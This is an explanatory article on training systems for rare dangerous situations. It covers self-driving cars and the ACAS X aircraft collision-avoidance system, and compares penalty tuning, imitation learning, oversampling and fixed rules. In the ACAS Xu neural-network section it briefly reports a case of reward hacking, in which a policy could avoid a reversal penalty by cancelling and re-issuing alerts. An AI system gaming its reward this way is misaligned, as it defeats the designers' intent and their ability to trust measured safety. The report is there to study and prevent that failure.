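# Reward penalties versus demonstrations for teaching behavior in rare, high-stakes situations

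## Why rare dangerous situations are hard to train for, and four ways to try

Machine-learning systems that drive cars, fly aircraft, move robot arms or hold conversations learn most of their behavior from data. The situations in which a wrong action does the most harm are rare, so ordinary training data contains few or no examples of them. Engineers call these situations tail cases, after the thin end of a probability distribution. Developers prepare systems for tail cases in four main ways: they tune penalties for bad outcomes, supply examples of correct behavior to copy, show the system dangerous scenes more often than they occur in reality, and write fixed responses by hand. Most working systems combine the four, which makes it hard to tell which method was responsible for the result.

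A recent accident provides a concrete example for discussing the methods. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation. According to its notice, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

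The outcome in a scene like this depends on how fast the car passes the parked cars and how hard it brakes once the child is visible. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking that slowed this car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped a car going about 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²) in the same distance. Waymo's figures are rounded, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests how much can depend on the speed chosen before the child is visible.

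The car's policy is the trained function that maps its observations to actions. One way to change a policy is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward. Designers assign rewards to outcomes as numbers, perhaps a small positive one for progress and a small negative one for a harsh stop. A negative reward is called a penalty, and here there is a large one for hitting someone. A developer worried about the child would raise that penalty. If simulated children run out from behind SUVs, the policy learns to pass parked cars more slowly, because passing slowly leads to the penalty less often.

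Another developer might collect demonstrations, which are recorded examples of correct behavior from a human or another system. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce them. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when applied to a language or robot model that has already had general training. Recordings of careful drivers near schools can teach a policy to drive slowly there even if no child steps into the road in any of them, but they will seldom contain the emergency itself.

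Scenario oversampling makes rare scenes more common in training. For example, the developer takes the few recorded cases of a child running into the road, varies the child's speed and distance in a simulator, and makes such scenes one in every hundred. The policy still needs a reward or a demonstration to learn the right action in these scenes.

A hand-written rule requires no training. For example, a car can be programmed to brake fully if anything enters its lane within stopping distance, or to stay under 15 mph near a school at drop-off time. Such rules work from the first day, as long as their conditions hold and the sensors detect what the conditions mention. But they don't cover similar situations that their conditions leave out, so the school rule doesn't slow the car near a playground. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies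 for Near-Accident Driving*, considered it tedious, if not impossible, to write rules for every state of traffic, and said the gaps cause cars to drive unnaturally or fail in edge cases.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose one training scene in a million shows a child running into the road. Training adjusts the policy to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its actions are across all scenes. If the loss on a dangerous scene is about as large as on any other, these scenes contribute about a millionth of the average, so getting every one of them wrong barely raises it. Multiplying the loss on those scenes by a thousand raises their share to about a thousandth. Training also processes the data in small batches, and with 1,000 scenes per batch, about 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no such scene.

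Raising the share of dangerous scenes to 1% makes them 10,000 times more common in training, so the average batch now holds ten, but it also distorts how often danger follows a warning sign. For example, a shadow might move under the parked van before every child who runs out, and the same kind of shadow might appear in one ordinary scene in a hundred because of dogs, litter and people unloading shopping. A child would then follow the shadow about once in 10,000 times on the real road but half the time in the oversampled training set, so a policy fitted to that set will brake for shadows.

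Importance weights correct this bias. They multiply each scene's loss by the ratio of its real frequency to its training frequency, which is 0.0001 for the dangerous scenes and about 1.01 for the rest. The weighted average loss then equals the average over real traffic. The table shows what each arrangement achieves, assuming losses are similar in size across scenes.

| Training set | Dangerous scenes per batch of 1,000 | Their share of the average loss | Typical error in measuring their contribution from a million scenes |
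|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 0.001 | one millionth | about 100% |
| Raised to 1%, no weights | 10 | 1% | about 1%, for an inflated quantity |
| Raised to 1%, with weights | 10 | one millionth | about 1% |

So the weights keep the gain in precision but remove the extra emphasis. A developer who wants the policy to give children more attention than their frequency warrants has to leave the weights off, at least partly, which changes the training goal. This has nearly the same effect on the objective as multiplying the crash penalty by 10,000, except that the policy has scenes to learn from.

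Liu and Feng (2024) named the general problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* and gave a theorem about it. Training moves a policy's parameters in the direction of a gradient, which it estimates from samples. The theorem assumes that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average but that each one adds noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng compared an estimate that uses every scene with one that sets the ordinary scenes' contributions to zero. The variance of the all-scene estimate is at least 1/p times larger, where p is the probability of a dangerous scene, so at one in a million it is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, which is correct because they define rarity as minus the base-10 logarithm of p.

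The theorem assumes that the squared gradient is independent of whether a scene is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect this to hold roughly at the start of training and less well later. The better estimate also requires knowing which scenes are dangerous, and crash records alone are not enough to identify them. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) pointed out that the set should also include near misses, since a policy has to learn from escapes as well as collisions.

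According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of common to rare examples below about a thousand to one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving perception often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer of the events they still need to learn from. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) applies the same argument to robots and medical devices.

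Testing has the same problem. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n times p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million scenes takes three million scenes without a failure.

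Fatality rates are even harder to verify. Liu and Feng's preprint gives the human rate as about one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car does at least as well would take 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need almost fourteen years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, and strictly speaking, testing would have to start over for each new version of the policy.

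Simulation can avoid some of these problems. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the small probability that a measure of safety drops below a threshold in ordinary traffic. It does not try to prove a car correct, partly because nobody can define "correct" for, say, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Testers can deliberately oversample dangerous scenes and correct for the resulting bias with importance weights. However, Liu and Feng note that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the scene, which is why most of these tests cover short stretches of road with few moving vehicles.

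### What a larger penalty changes

Suppose the car passing the SUV knows the probability p that driving on will end in a crash. A crash carries a penalty of 1,000. Braking always prevents the crash but carries a penalty of 1, for the delay and the jolt. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 1,000 × p, and a car that minimizes its expected penalty brakes when that exceeds 1, or when p is above 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the penalty for braking divided by the penalty for a crash.

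Doubling the crash penalty to 2,000 halves the threshold to 0.05%, so the car now also brakes in scenes where the chance of a crash is between 0.05% and 0.1%. In those scenes it brakes between 1,000 and 2,000 times for each crash it prevents, and every other stop is a false alarm. Under the new penalties, those stops are worthwhile. Whether they are worthwhile on the road depends on whether a crash really is 2,000 times as bad as a needless stop, given that needless stops also lead to rear-end collisions and make passengers give up on the service. Liu and Feng describe the same tension in predicting where a jaywalker will go, since a small error makes the car too cautious or causes an accident, depending on its direction.

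Raising the penalty lowers the probability of a collision at which the policy brakes, but it doesn't improve the policy's estimate of p. Say the true odds of a child behind this SUV are one in a hundred, but the policy has never met the situation and behaves as if they were one in a million. With a crash penalty of 1,000, or even 100,000, it drives on. Only a penalty above a million makes it brake, and it then also brakes for everything else on the road that looks riskier than one in a million, so it hardly moves. In RL, the penalty affects the policy only when a simulated collision happens, so if the simulator contains no children, even a very large penalty won't teach the policy about them.

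A severe penalty can be useful when training includes the dangerous situations. Cao and colleagues built simulated scenes close to an accident, such as a left turn in which a truck hides an oncoming car. The right action is to go if the hidden car is slow, but to stop if it is slightly faster. Learned policies tend to vary smoothly from one state to the next, so an action learned in one of these scenes may be wrong in a very similar one. The researchers therefore used imitation learning from demonstrations to produce two driving styles, one aggressive and one timid. RL learned only when to switch between them, with an extremely large negative reward for a collision. In simulation, the combination was safer and more efficient than imitation alone or either style on its own. Both the imitation learning and the RL depended on training scenes designed to contain the danger.

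People who adjust penalties often say that they are shaping the reward. In its broad sense the phrase covers any added or altered reward term meant to guide learning. It also has a strict sense, which carries a guarantee that penalty tuning lacks. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step from s to a next state s' the amount

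F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. Every policy that is optimal with this addition is optimal without it, and the reverse. Unless one makes further assumptions about the environment, no other form of addition is safe in this way.

To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s. The added reward changes this total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a simulated bicycle that, without potentials, was rewarded for riding toward its goal but not penalized for riding away, and went round in circles. With potentials, riding away cancels the reward from riding toward the goal.

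Raising a crash penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 is not shaping in this strict sense. If the extra 1,000 were written as a drop in potential on entering the crash state, the formula would add 1,000 back on leaving that state, and the two would cancel. If the episode ends at the crash, the end state must have a potential of zero, so there is no drop. The braking example also shows that the larger penalty is not shaping. At odds of 0.07%, the best action is to drive on under the smaller penalty and to brake under the larger one. The developer wanted this change in the optimal policy, but potential-based shaping rules it out. The size of a penalty reflects the developer's judgment about what matters, and no theorem guarantees a good policy if that judgment is wrong.

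### How small errors of imitation add up

Demonstrations avoid the question of how many needless stops equal one crash, since the demonstrator has already settled it. But a cloned policy trains only on states the expert visited, and its own actions can lead it to others. If it passes the parked cars a little closer than the human drivers did, its view matches none of the recordings and no recording shows how to steer back, so its next error is likely to be larger. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy itself causes it.

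Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result, a policy π that errs with probability ε on the expert's states has, over T steps, a total cost J satisfying

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

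where π* is the expert and no single step can cost more than 1. The square comes from the worst case. A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and it may spoil all the steps that remain. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. At an error rate of 0.1%, mistakes that led nowhere would average 0.1 over that time; the bound allows 10. There are problems in which the cost does grow this fast. If the expert could recover from any slip within a few steps, the growth is only proportional to T for a policy that keeps its error low on the states it reaches itself, and the algorithm DAgger pursues this by asking the expert what to do in those states.

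For more than a decade many researchers took the quadratic bound as the natural price of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way earlier work measured error. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy by how little probability it gave to the expert's action and which language models already use. With n demonstrations the shortfall against a deterministic expert is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

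8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of total reward in an episode and |Π| counts the candidate policies. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can cost something, R itself grows with T, and the dependence is linear instead of quadratic. The idea behind the proof is that the learner and the expert travel the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the clone's shortfall.

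The bound assumes that the expert is one of the candidate policies, that the policy shares its parameters across time steps so that |Π| does not grow with T, and that the expert is deterministic. With a stochastic expert, the error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. Later work suggests that real systems often violate these assumptions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning error depended strongly on episode length when the learner could not represent its expert, and attributes the compounding more to that mismatch than to a shortage of data. A self-driving car has a similar problem when it copies people who can see things its sensors miss.

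Careless demonstrators also increase the amount of data needed. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that if the recorded expert acts at random a fraction η of the time, matching the clean expert from recordings alone takes about (1 − η)^−(T+2) times as much data, where T is the number of steps in the task. At 1% noise, that factor is roughly 3 for 100 steps and 24,000 for 1,000 steps. If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the data needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

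Steering and braking raise a further problem because they are continuous, so a learner can never match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that draw actions from a richer probability distribution, did better in their simulations. Plain cloning also succeeds in their analysis when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, which supports recording imperfect approaches and recoveries along with perfect driving.

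None of these results removes the problem of rarity. A policy that copies the expert perfectly except in one episode in a million, where it loses everything, falls short of the expert by a millionth of R on average. Even with every condition met, the bound of Foster and colleagues rules that policy out only when n exceeds eight million times the logarithm. A cloned policy can do very well on long drives and still fail when the child appears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, states that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a closed-loop test, where the policy's own actions determine what it faces next, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets there.

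### Three meanings of "generalizes to the tail"

Coverage is also the first thing to check when a developer reports that a policy "generalizes to the tail." The phrase can mean three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The most modest of these is handling harder scenes of a known kind. For example, training included children running out from behind vehicles, and the test makes the child faster, the gap shorter or the light worse. Oversampling suits this case well because a simulator can vary all three. But the left turn behind the truck shows that scenes may differ very little and still require opposite actions, so a policy can pass at one distance and fail at a slightly different one.

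New combinations of familiar hazards are harder to handle. A driving policy may have trained on children running into the road, icy roads, and oncoming buses that block a swerve, but never on all three at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) formalizes a version of this problem for language models. It bounds the error in a chained task by the single-step error multiplied by a coverage factor, which compares how often the chain visits each context with how often training did. Suppose a task always passes through some context once, and only one in 10,000 training examples covered that context. The factor is then at least 10,000, so even a single-step error of 0.01% gives a bound of at least 100%, which guarantees nothing about the whole task. The proof concerns chains of skills in text, so applying it to cars is an analogy, but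 it explains why a policy trained on each part can still fail on the combination.

The last meaning is a new kind of situation, such as a sinkhole opening or a light aircraft landing on the highway. Training included no examples of it, so the coverage factor would require division by zero, and the bound no longer applies. A crash penalty ranks the outcome as terrible but doesn't indicate which action leads to it. Designers can't oversample a scene that nobody has thought of. A handwritten rule may still apply if it is broad, such as "stop for anything solid in the lane", and a demonstration may help if the policy learned a general caution about blocked views from it. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so most of what a new driver knows about children and sinkholes must come from somewhere other than driving. They suggest large pretrained language and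 vision models as a substitute for that background, but warn that such models also produce false information.

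## Aircraft collision avoidance, from written rules to tuned costs

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for the rare emergency in which air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart and they are less than a minute from colliding. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates where they are heading and, if necessary, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or level off. It chooses these advisories using hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes most of its advisories from a policy that a computer derived from a list of penalties, so the two systems allow a comparison of rules and tuned penalties on the same task.

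The central TCAS rule divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing. Aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. If that time falls below a threshold and the altitude gap also looks too small, TCAS issues an advisory. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives thresholds from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 at high altitude. Many other rules allow for imprecise sensors and aircraft that don't fly straight, and the detailed specification is 744 pages long.

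Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, report that people no longer knew why some of these rules existed, and that a correction to one part of the logic had caused unexpected changes in others. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the latest version of TCAS, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate despite containing only a few changes. TCAS had substantially reduced the risk of collision, but more than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations. About half came when one aircraft passed another with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

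### From a model of encounters to a lookup table

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed an approach in which engineers describe how encounters unfold and how bad each outcome is. A computer then works out the advice, which engineers used to write themselves.

The description is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each possible next state is known and depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For ACAS X, the state includes the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time left until they meet. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The probabilities account for how the aircraft might change course in the next second and how promptly the pilot might respond.

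Designers then assign a cost to each outcome. The largest is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Smaller costs apply to issuing an alert, strengthening it (for example, from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to one of 2,500) and reversing it from climb to descend. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports example values that Michael Castle, a systems engineer contracted to the FAA, gave at a 2014 forum: −1 for a near collision, −0.01 for an alert, and a small reward of 0.0001 for "clear of conflict". As with the braking car, the ratio sets a threshold. If the only choice were between alerting now and never alerting, an alert would be worthwhile when it lowered the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

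But the system can wait a second and decide then. Suppose an encounter has a 3% chance of ending in a near collision without an alert, and alerting now would cut this to 0.2%. With Castle's costs, alerting now has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. Now suppose that in 70% of such cases the other aircraft levels off within a second and the danger passes. In the remaining 30%, the risk rises to 10%, and an alert at that point cuts it to 1%. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.3 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.006, half as much. It avoids 70% of the alerts but raises the risk of a near collision from 0.2% to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but ACAS X involves the same trade-off and tends to alert later than TCAS.

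Dynamic programming makes this comparison for every state. It starts from states whose outcome is already known and works backward, using the equation

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · min Q(s', a')

where C is the immediate cost of action a in state s, P is the probability of moving to state s', the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a' available there. The result Q is the total expected cost of taking an action now and the best actions afterward. Engineers divide the continuous quantities into steps, compute Q for each combination and store the results in a lookup table.

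Stroeve counts dynamic programming as a form of reinforcement learning, but unlike training by trial and error, it computes an entry for every state in the table, however rarely aircraft reach it. A state's rarity therefore doesn't make its entry less accurate. The method does depend on correct probabilities for what happens next and on state variables that capture everything relevant. The design that Castle described had five state variables, and a hazard that they don't capture has no entry of its own.

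In flight, ACAS X represents its uncertainty about the other aircraft as a weighted set of possible positions and velocities. Every second, it looks up the cost of each advisory for these possibilities and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost. In one of Castle's examples, not alerting had a cost of 0.8 and leveling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system advised leveling off.

Hand-written rules are still used alongside the table to prevent two aircraft from both being ordered to climb and to suppress advisories close to the ground. By Stroeve's count, the published standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, defines 362 algorithms on 489 pages.

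### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting the costs, through nine versions of the table. They measured safety on millions of simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. After each round, the team listed where ACAS X fell short, identified the costs responsible, and changed them by hand or with an automatic optimizer.

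The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the last version it was 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS, a reduction of 59%. Near collisions that the system itself caused, by sending an aircraft into a conflict, fell by half.

All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS. So the safety gain came mainly from optimizing against a probabilistic model, and most of the tuning went into making the advice acceptable to pilots and controllers. The early versions had problems because their cost functions left things out.

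| Behavior, compared with TCAS | Early versions | Change to the costs | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to climb or descend | More, in the first three versions | Higher alert cost, plus a new term for how far the order departs from the current vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many in the first version | Higher reversal cost, and an infinite cost for any further reversal | 68% fewer |
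| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more in the first version | Repeated tuning to confine crossings to suitable encounters | 53% fewer |

The first three versions issued fewer alerts in total than TCAS, but more of them ordered a climb or descent, which disrupts traffic far more than telling pilots to level off where they already planned to. The costs evidently differed too little between the two kinds of alert. After the team added a cost term that grew with the change in vertical speed, the optimizer replaced many climbs and descents with gentler advice.

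In one encounter, the first version also reversed its orders ten times in 21 seconds, which would have confused the pilots and still failed to separate the aircraft. The infinite cost that stopped this is a handwritten rule expressed as a penalty. No probability of a collision can outweigh it, so the system won't reverse a second time even if that is the only way to avoid a collision.

Holland and colleagues give two figures for the overall fall in alerts, 59% in the abstract and summary table and 50% in the text, and don't reconcile them. A later version of ACAS X had 52% fewer alerts than TCAS on a larger set of recorded encounters, according to FAA figures reprinted in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which suggests that about half is the safer figure to quote. Either number may somewhat overstate the reduction, because the recordings came from a program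 for monitoring TCAS advisories and would include few encounters in which ACAS X would have given an advisory but TCAS did not.

### Why nobody copied the pilots

Demonstrations contributed almost nothing to this result. Few pilots have escaped a real near collision, and those who did had seconds to act on partial information, so their choices are a poor standard for a system that can compare every option in advance. Designers could have used the hundreds of thousands of recorded TCAS encounters as demonstrations, but a policy trained to copy TCAS would also have copied its unnecessary alerts. They also needed examples less than designers of driving systems do, because they could define a near collision with two numbers and easily simulate millions of encounters.

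People taught the system what good advice looks like by tuning its costs to reflect their judgments. Holland and colleagues examined hundreds of encounters individually over the nine rounds. They accepted a reversal, for instance, only if the other aircraft had maneuvered after the first alert and created the danger. Otherwise, they reasoned, the first alert should have been better. The recorded radar tracks also captured human behavior, but they were used to predict what aircraft would do, not as examples of how to escape.

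Researchers have tried imitation in limited ways. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists one collision-avoidance system that combined demonstrations with RL, aiming to make its decisions easier to interpret. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) describes another project, in which engineers trained a neural network to reproduce a lookup table for horizontal maneuvers. The table supplied the demonstrations, and the network needed only megabytes of storage instead of gigabytes. However, it could not run once a second, as ACAS X requires.

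### Tuned and judged on similar encounters

The main objection to these results is that the designers tuned the costs on simulations much like the ones later used to measure success. If the simulated encounters differ from real ones, or the simulated pilots and instruments are too reliable, nine rounds of tuning could have fit the policy to those errors.

Results on other sets of encounters partly test whether the earlier version was overfitted. In the FAA figures, a later version of ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% on a set of 75 million encounters and by 54% on a set of 100,000. On encounters from the US radar model, which Holland's team had also used, the reduction was about 20%, down from 59% in 2013. This drop doesn't prove that the earlier version was overfitted, because the logic had changed and the test settings may have too. But the results vary too much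 for a single percentage to describe how much safer ACAS X is.

Lee and colleagues, who worked on validating ACAS X, developed adaptive stress testing, which uses RL to search for the system's failures. The learner controls the random events in a simulation, here the maneuvers that pilots make when they have no advisory to follow. It receives a reward for causing a near collision, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't cause one. The reward also includes the log probability of each event, which steers the learner toward the most likely paths to failure. Without that term, it would find many near collisions in which a pilot dives at the other aircraft for no reason.

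The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the learner then chose the most harmful plausible chance events, so these counts are not failure rates. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions. In several failures, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. An aircraft told to climb while it was above the other was below it by the time the pilot acted.

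In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three were then given the same vertical speed, so they converged without gaining any separation. The handwritten coordination rules caused this because they decide which aircraft climbs and which descends for only one pair at a time. Better costs in the table would not have fixed it. The developers already knew about the problem, which TCAS also had.

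The team also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other succeeded. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Because one starting point can produce several near collisions, it is fairer to compare the number of starting points that led to failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it tends to wait, which leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Designers had accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts.

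Stress testing covers rarer events than random simulation, but this study took its probabilities from the same US radar model. It also assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always comply after a fixed delay. Dutch researchers relaxed both of these assumptions. Stroeve points out that earlier validation studies simulated each encounter with perfect instruments, then added a random altimeter error to the final distance between the aircraft. But an error during the encounter can change the advice. In one example, two aircraft are descending and only one pilot follows the advisories. With perfect instruments, ACAS Xa tells that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb after five seconds, and the aircraft miss by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, it can instead tell the pilot to descend faster, which ends in a near collision.

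Simulating altimeter errors throughout the encounter raised the estimated probability of a near collision for both systems, but more for ACAS Xa:

| Encounter type | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simplified treatment of altimeter errors. The 63% looks worse than it is, because sensor errors add very little risk in absolute terms when aircraft only turn. When aircraft change vertical speed, the errors add more risk, and more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Even so, without these errors, ACAS Xa had a considerably lower risk than TCAS in most encounter types where the risk wasn't already near zero. Differences in how pilots responded affected risk more than the choice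 between the two systems.

Van Beek's Delft master's thesis, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (2021), reached similar findings. Van Beek built encounters by hand instead of drawing them from a radar model, and ran each uncertain case 10,000 times. ACAS Xa generally had a lower probability of a near collision than TCAS II, but it was more sensitive to slow responses, altimeter errors and pilots who ignore advisories. Doubling any of these roughly doubled its risk. Stroeve supervised the thesis and both studies used the same simulator, so they are not fully independent.

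Together these studies support the claim that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS, but how much safer is uncertain. Outside experts can't easily trace the sensitivity to particular costs, because the published standard omits the cost function that produced the table.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

The table's size is limited, and each added variable multiplies the number of entries. Cone and colleagues estimate that a table for combined horizontal and vertical maneuvers would take up terabytes. ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, therefore uses separate tables for the two directions. A neural network trained by deep RL could choose both maneuvers together, but an earlier attempt performed worse than the tables, partly because its rewards were poorly chosen.

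Cone and colleagues tried to find better rewards automatically. They fixed the penalty for a near collision at 1 and used an optimizer to set the penalties for alerting, reversing and ending an alert. Without the penalty for ending an alert, a policy could avoid the reversal penalty by canceling a climb order and ordering a descent a moment later, a simple case of reward hacking.

For each set of penalties, the researchers trained three networks for six hours and tested them on 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in a near collision without any action. They scored the results against those of ACAS Xu, with 80% of the weight on the alert rate and only 5% on near collisions. The alert rate got most of the weight because many of the networks had learned to avoid collisions by alerting almost all the time.

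| System | Near collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep RL, original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Deep RL, tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut near collisions by 61%, but the network alerted about a third more often. The best penalty found for an alert was 0.0007, down from 0.01. After 147 rounds of tuning, the network still had about two and a half times as many near collisions as ACAS Xu. The final comparison used the same encounters that had guided the tuning, so it is weak evidence of how the network would perform on others.

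Training by trial and error caused two problems that dynamic programming does not have. Identical penalties could produce very different policies. With one set, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Because of this, the optimizer kept returning to unstable regions, and the researchers had to choose some of the penalties by hand.

The other problem came from oversampling near collisions. About 40% of training encounters would have ended in a near collision without action, compared with roughly 1% of a 50,000-encounter sample from the standard set. Cone and colleagues suspect that this made many networks so cautious that they alerted in every encounter. If so, it is the same bias that makes a driving policy trained on oversampled scenarios brake for shadows. A table avoids this bias because it uses the probabilities that engineers set.

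### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The European Union (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or are authorized to carry more than 19 passengers to have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. FlightGlobal reported that the rule took effect on March 10, 2025.

A 2025 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington has increased the pressure to adopt ACAS X in the United States. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because of its altitude limits, and the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. These limits are a hand-written rule that prevents TCAS from ordering maneuvers close to the ground. ACAS X replaces the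 rest of the logic but has such limits too, so adopting it would not by itself remove this gap.

The NTSB (2026), the federal accident investigator, simulated a helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development. In the simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than half, even though the altitude limits on the airplane's TCAS were unchanged. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the pilots' union ALPA, lists a move to ACAS X on new and existing aircraft among the NTSB's recommendations. A bill that the NTSB assessed in February would have the FAA work to get the ACAS Xr standard published, with action due by the end of 2026, but it exempts military aircraft such as the helicopter in the collision.

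Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate lawmakers agreed in November to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. They were still negotiating the provisions on military aviation. ACAS X can use these broadcasts, which are more precise than the transponder measurements TCAS relies on, but a receiver alone doesn't give a pilot instructions on which way to turn or whether to climb.

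## Waymo's comparison of imitation, rewards and harder training scenes

The designers of ACAS X could work without demonstrations because two numbers define a near collision. No short formula defines good driving, but Waymo and other companies have recorded a lot of it. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses Waymo's recordings to compare imitation, RL and a combination of the two. It also varies the training scenes, so the results show roughly how much each change contributed. The experiment took place entirely in simulation and predates the large models that Waymo's cars now use.

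Lu and colleagues split more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes and used 6.4 million of them for training. They trained four kinds of policy. The simplest uses behavior cloning to copy the recorded driving. MGAIL (model-based generative adversarial imitation learning) also copies the recordings, but the policy drives in the simulator while it learns. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the recorded driving, and training adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an RL method that learns from reward alone. BC-SAC, which the researchers proposed, adds cloning to SAC.

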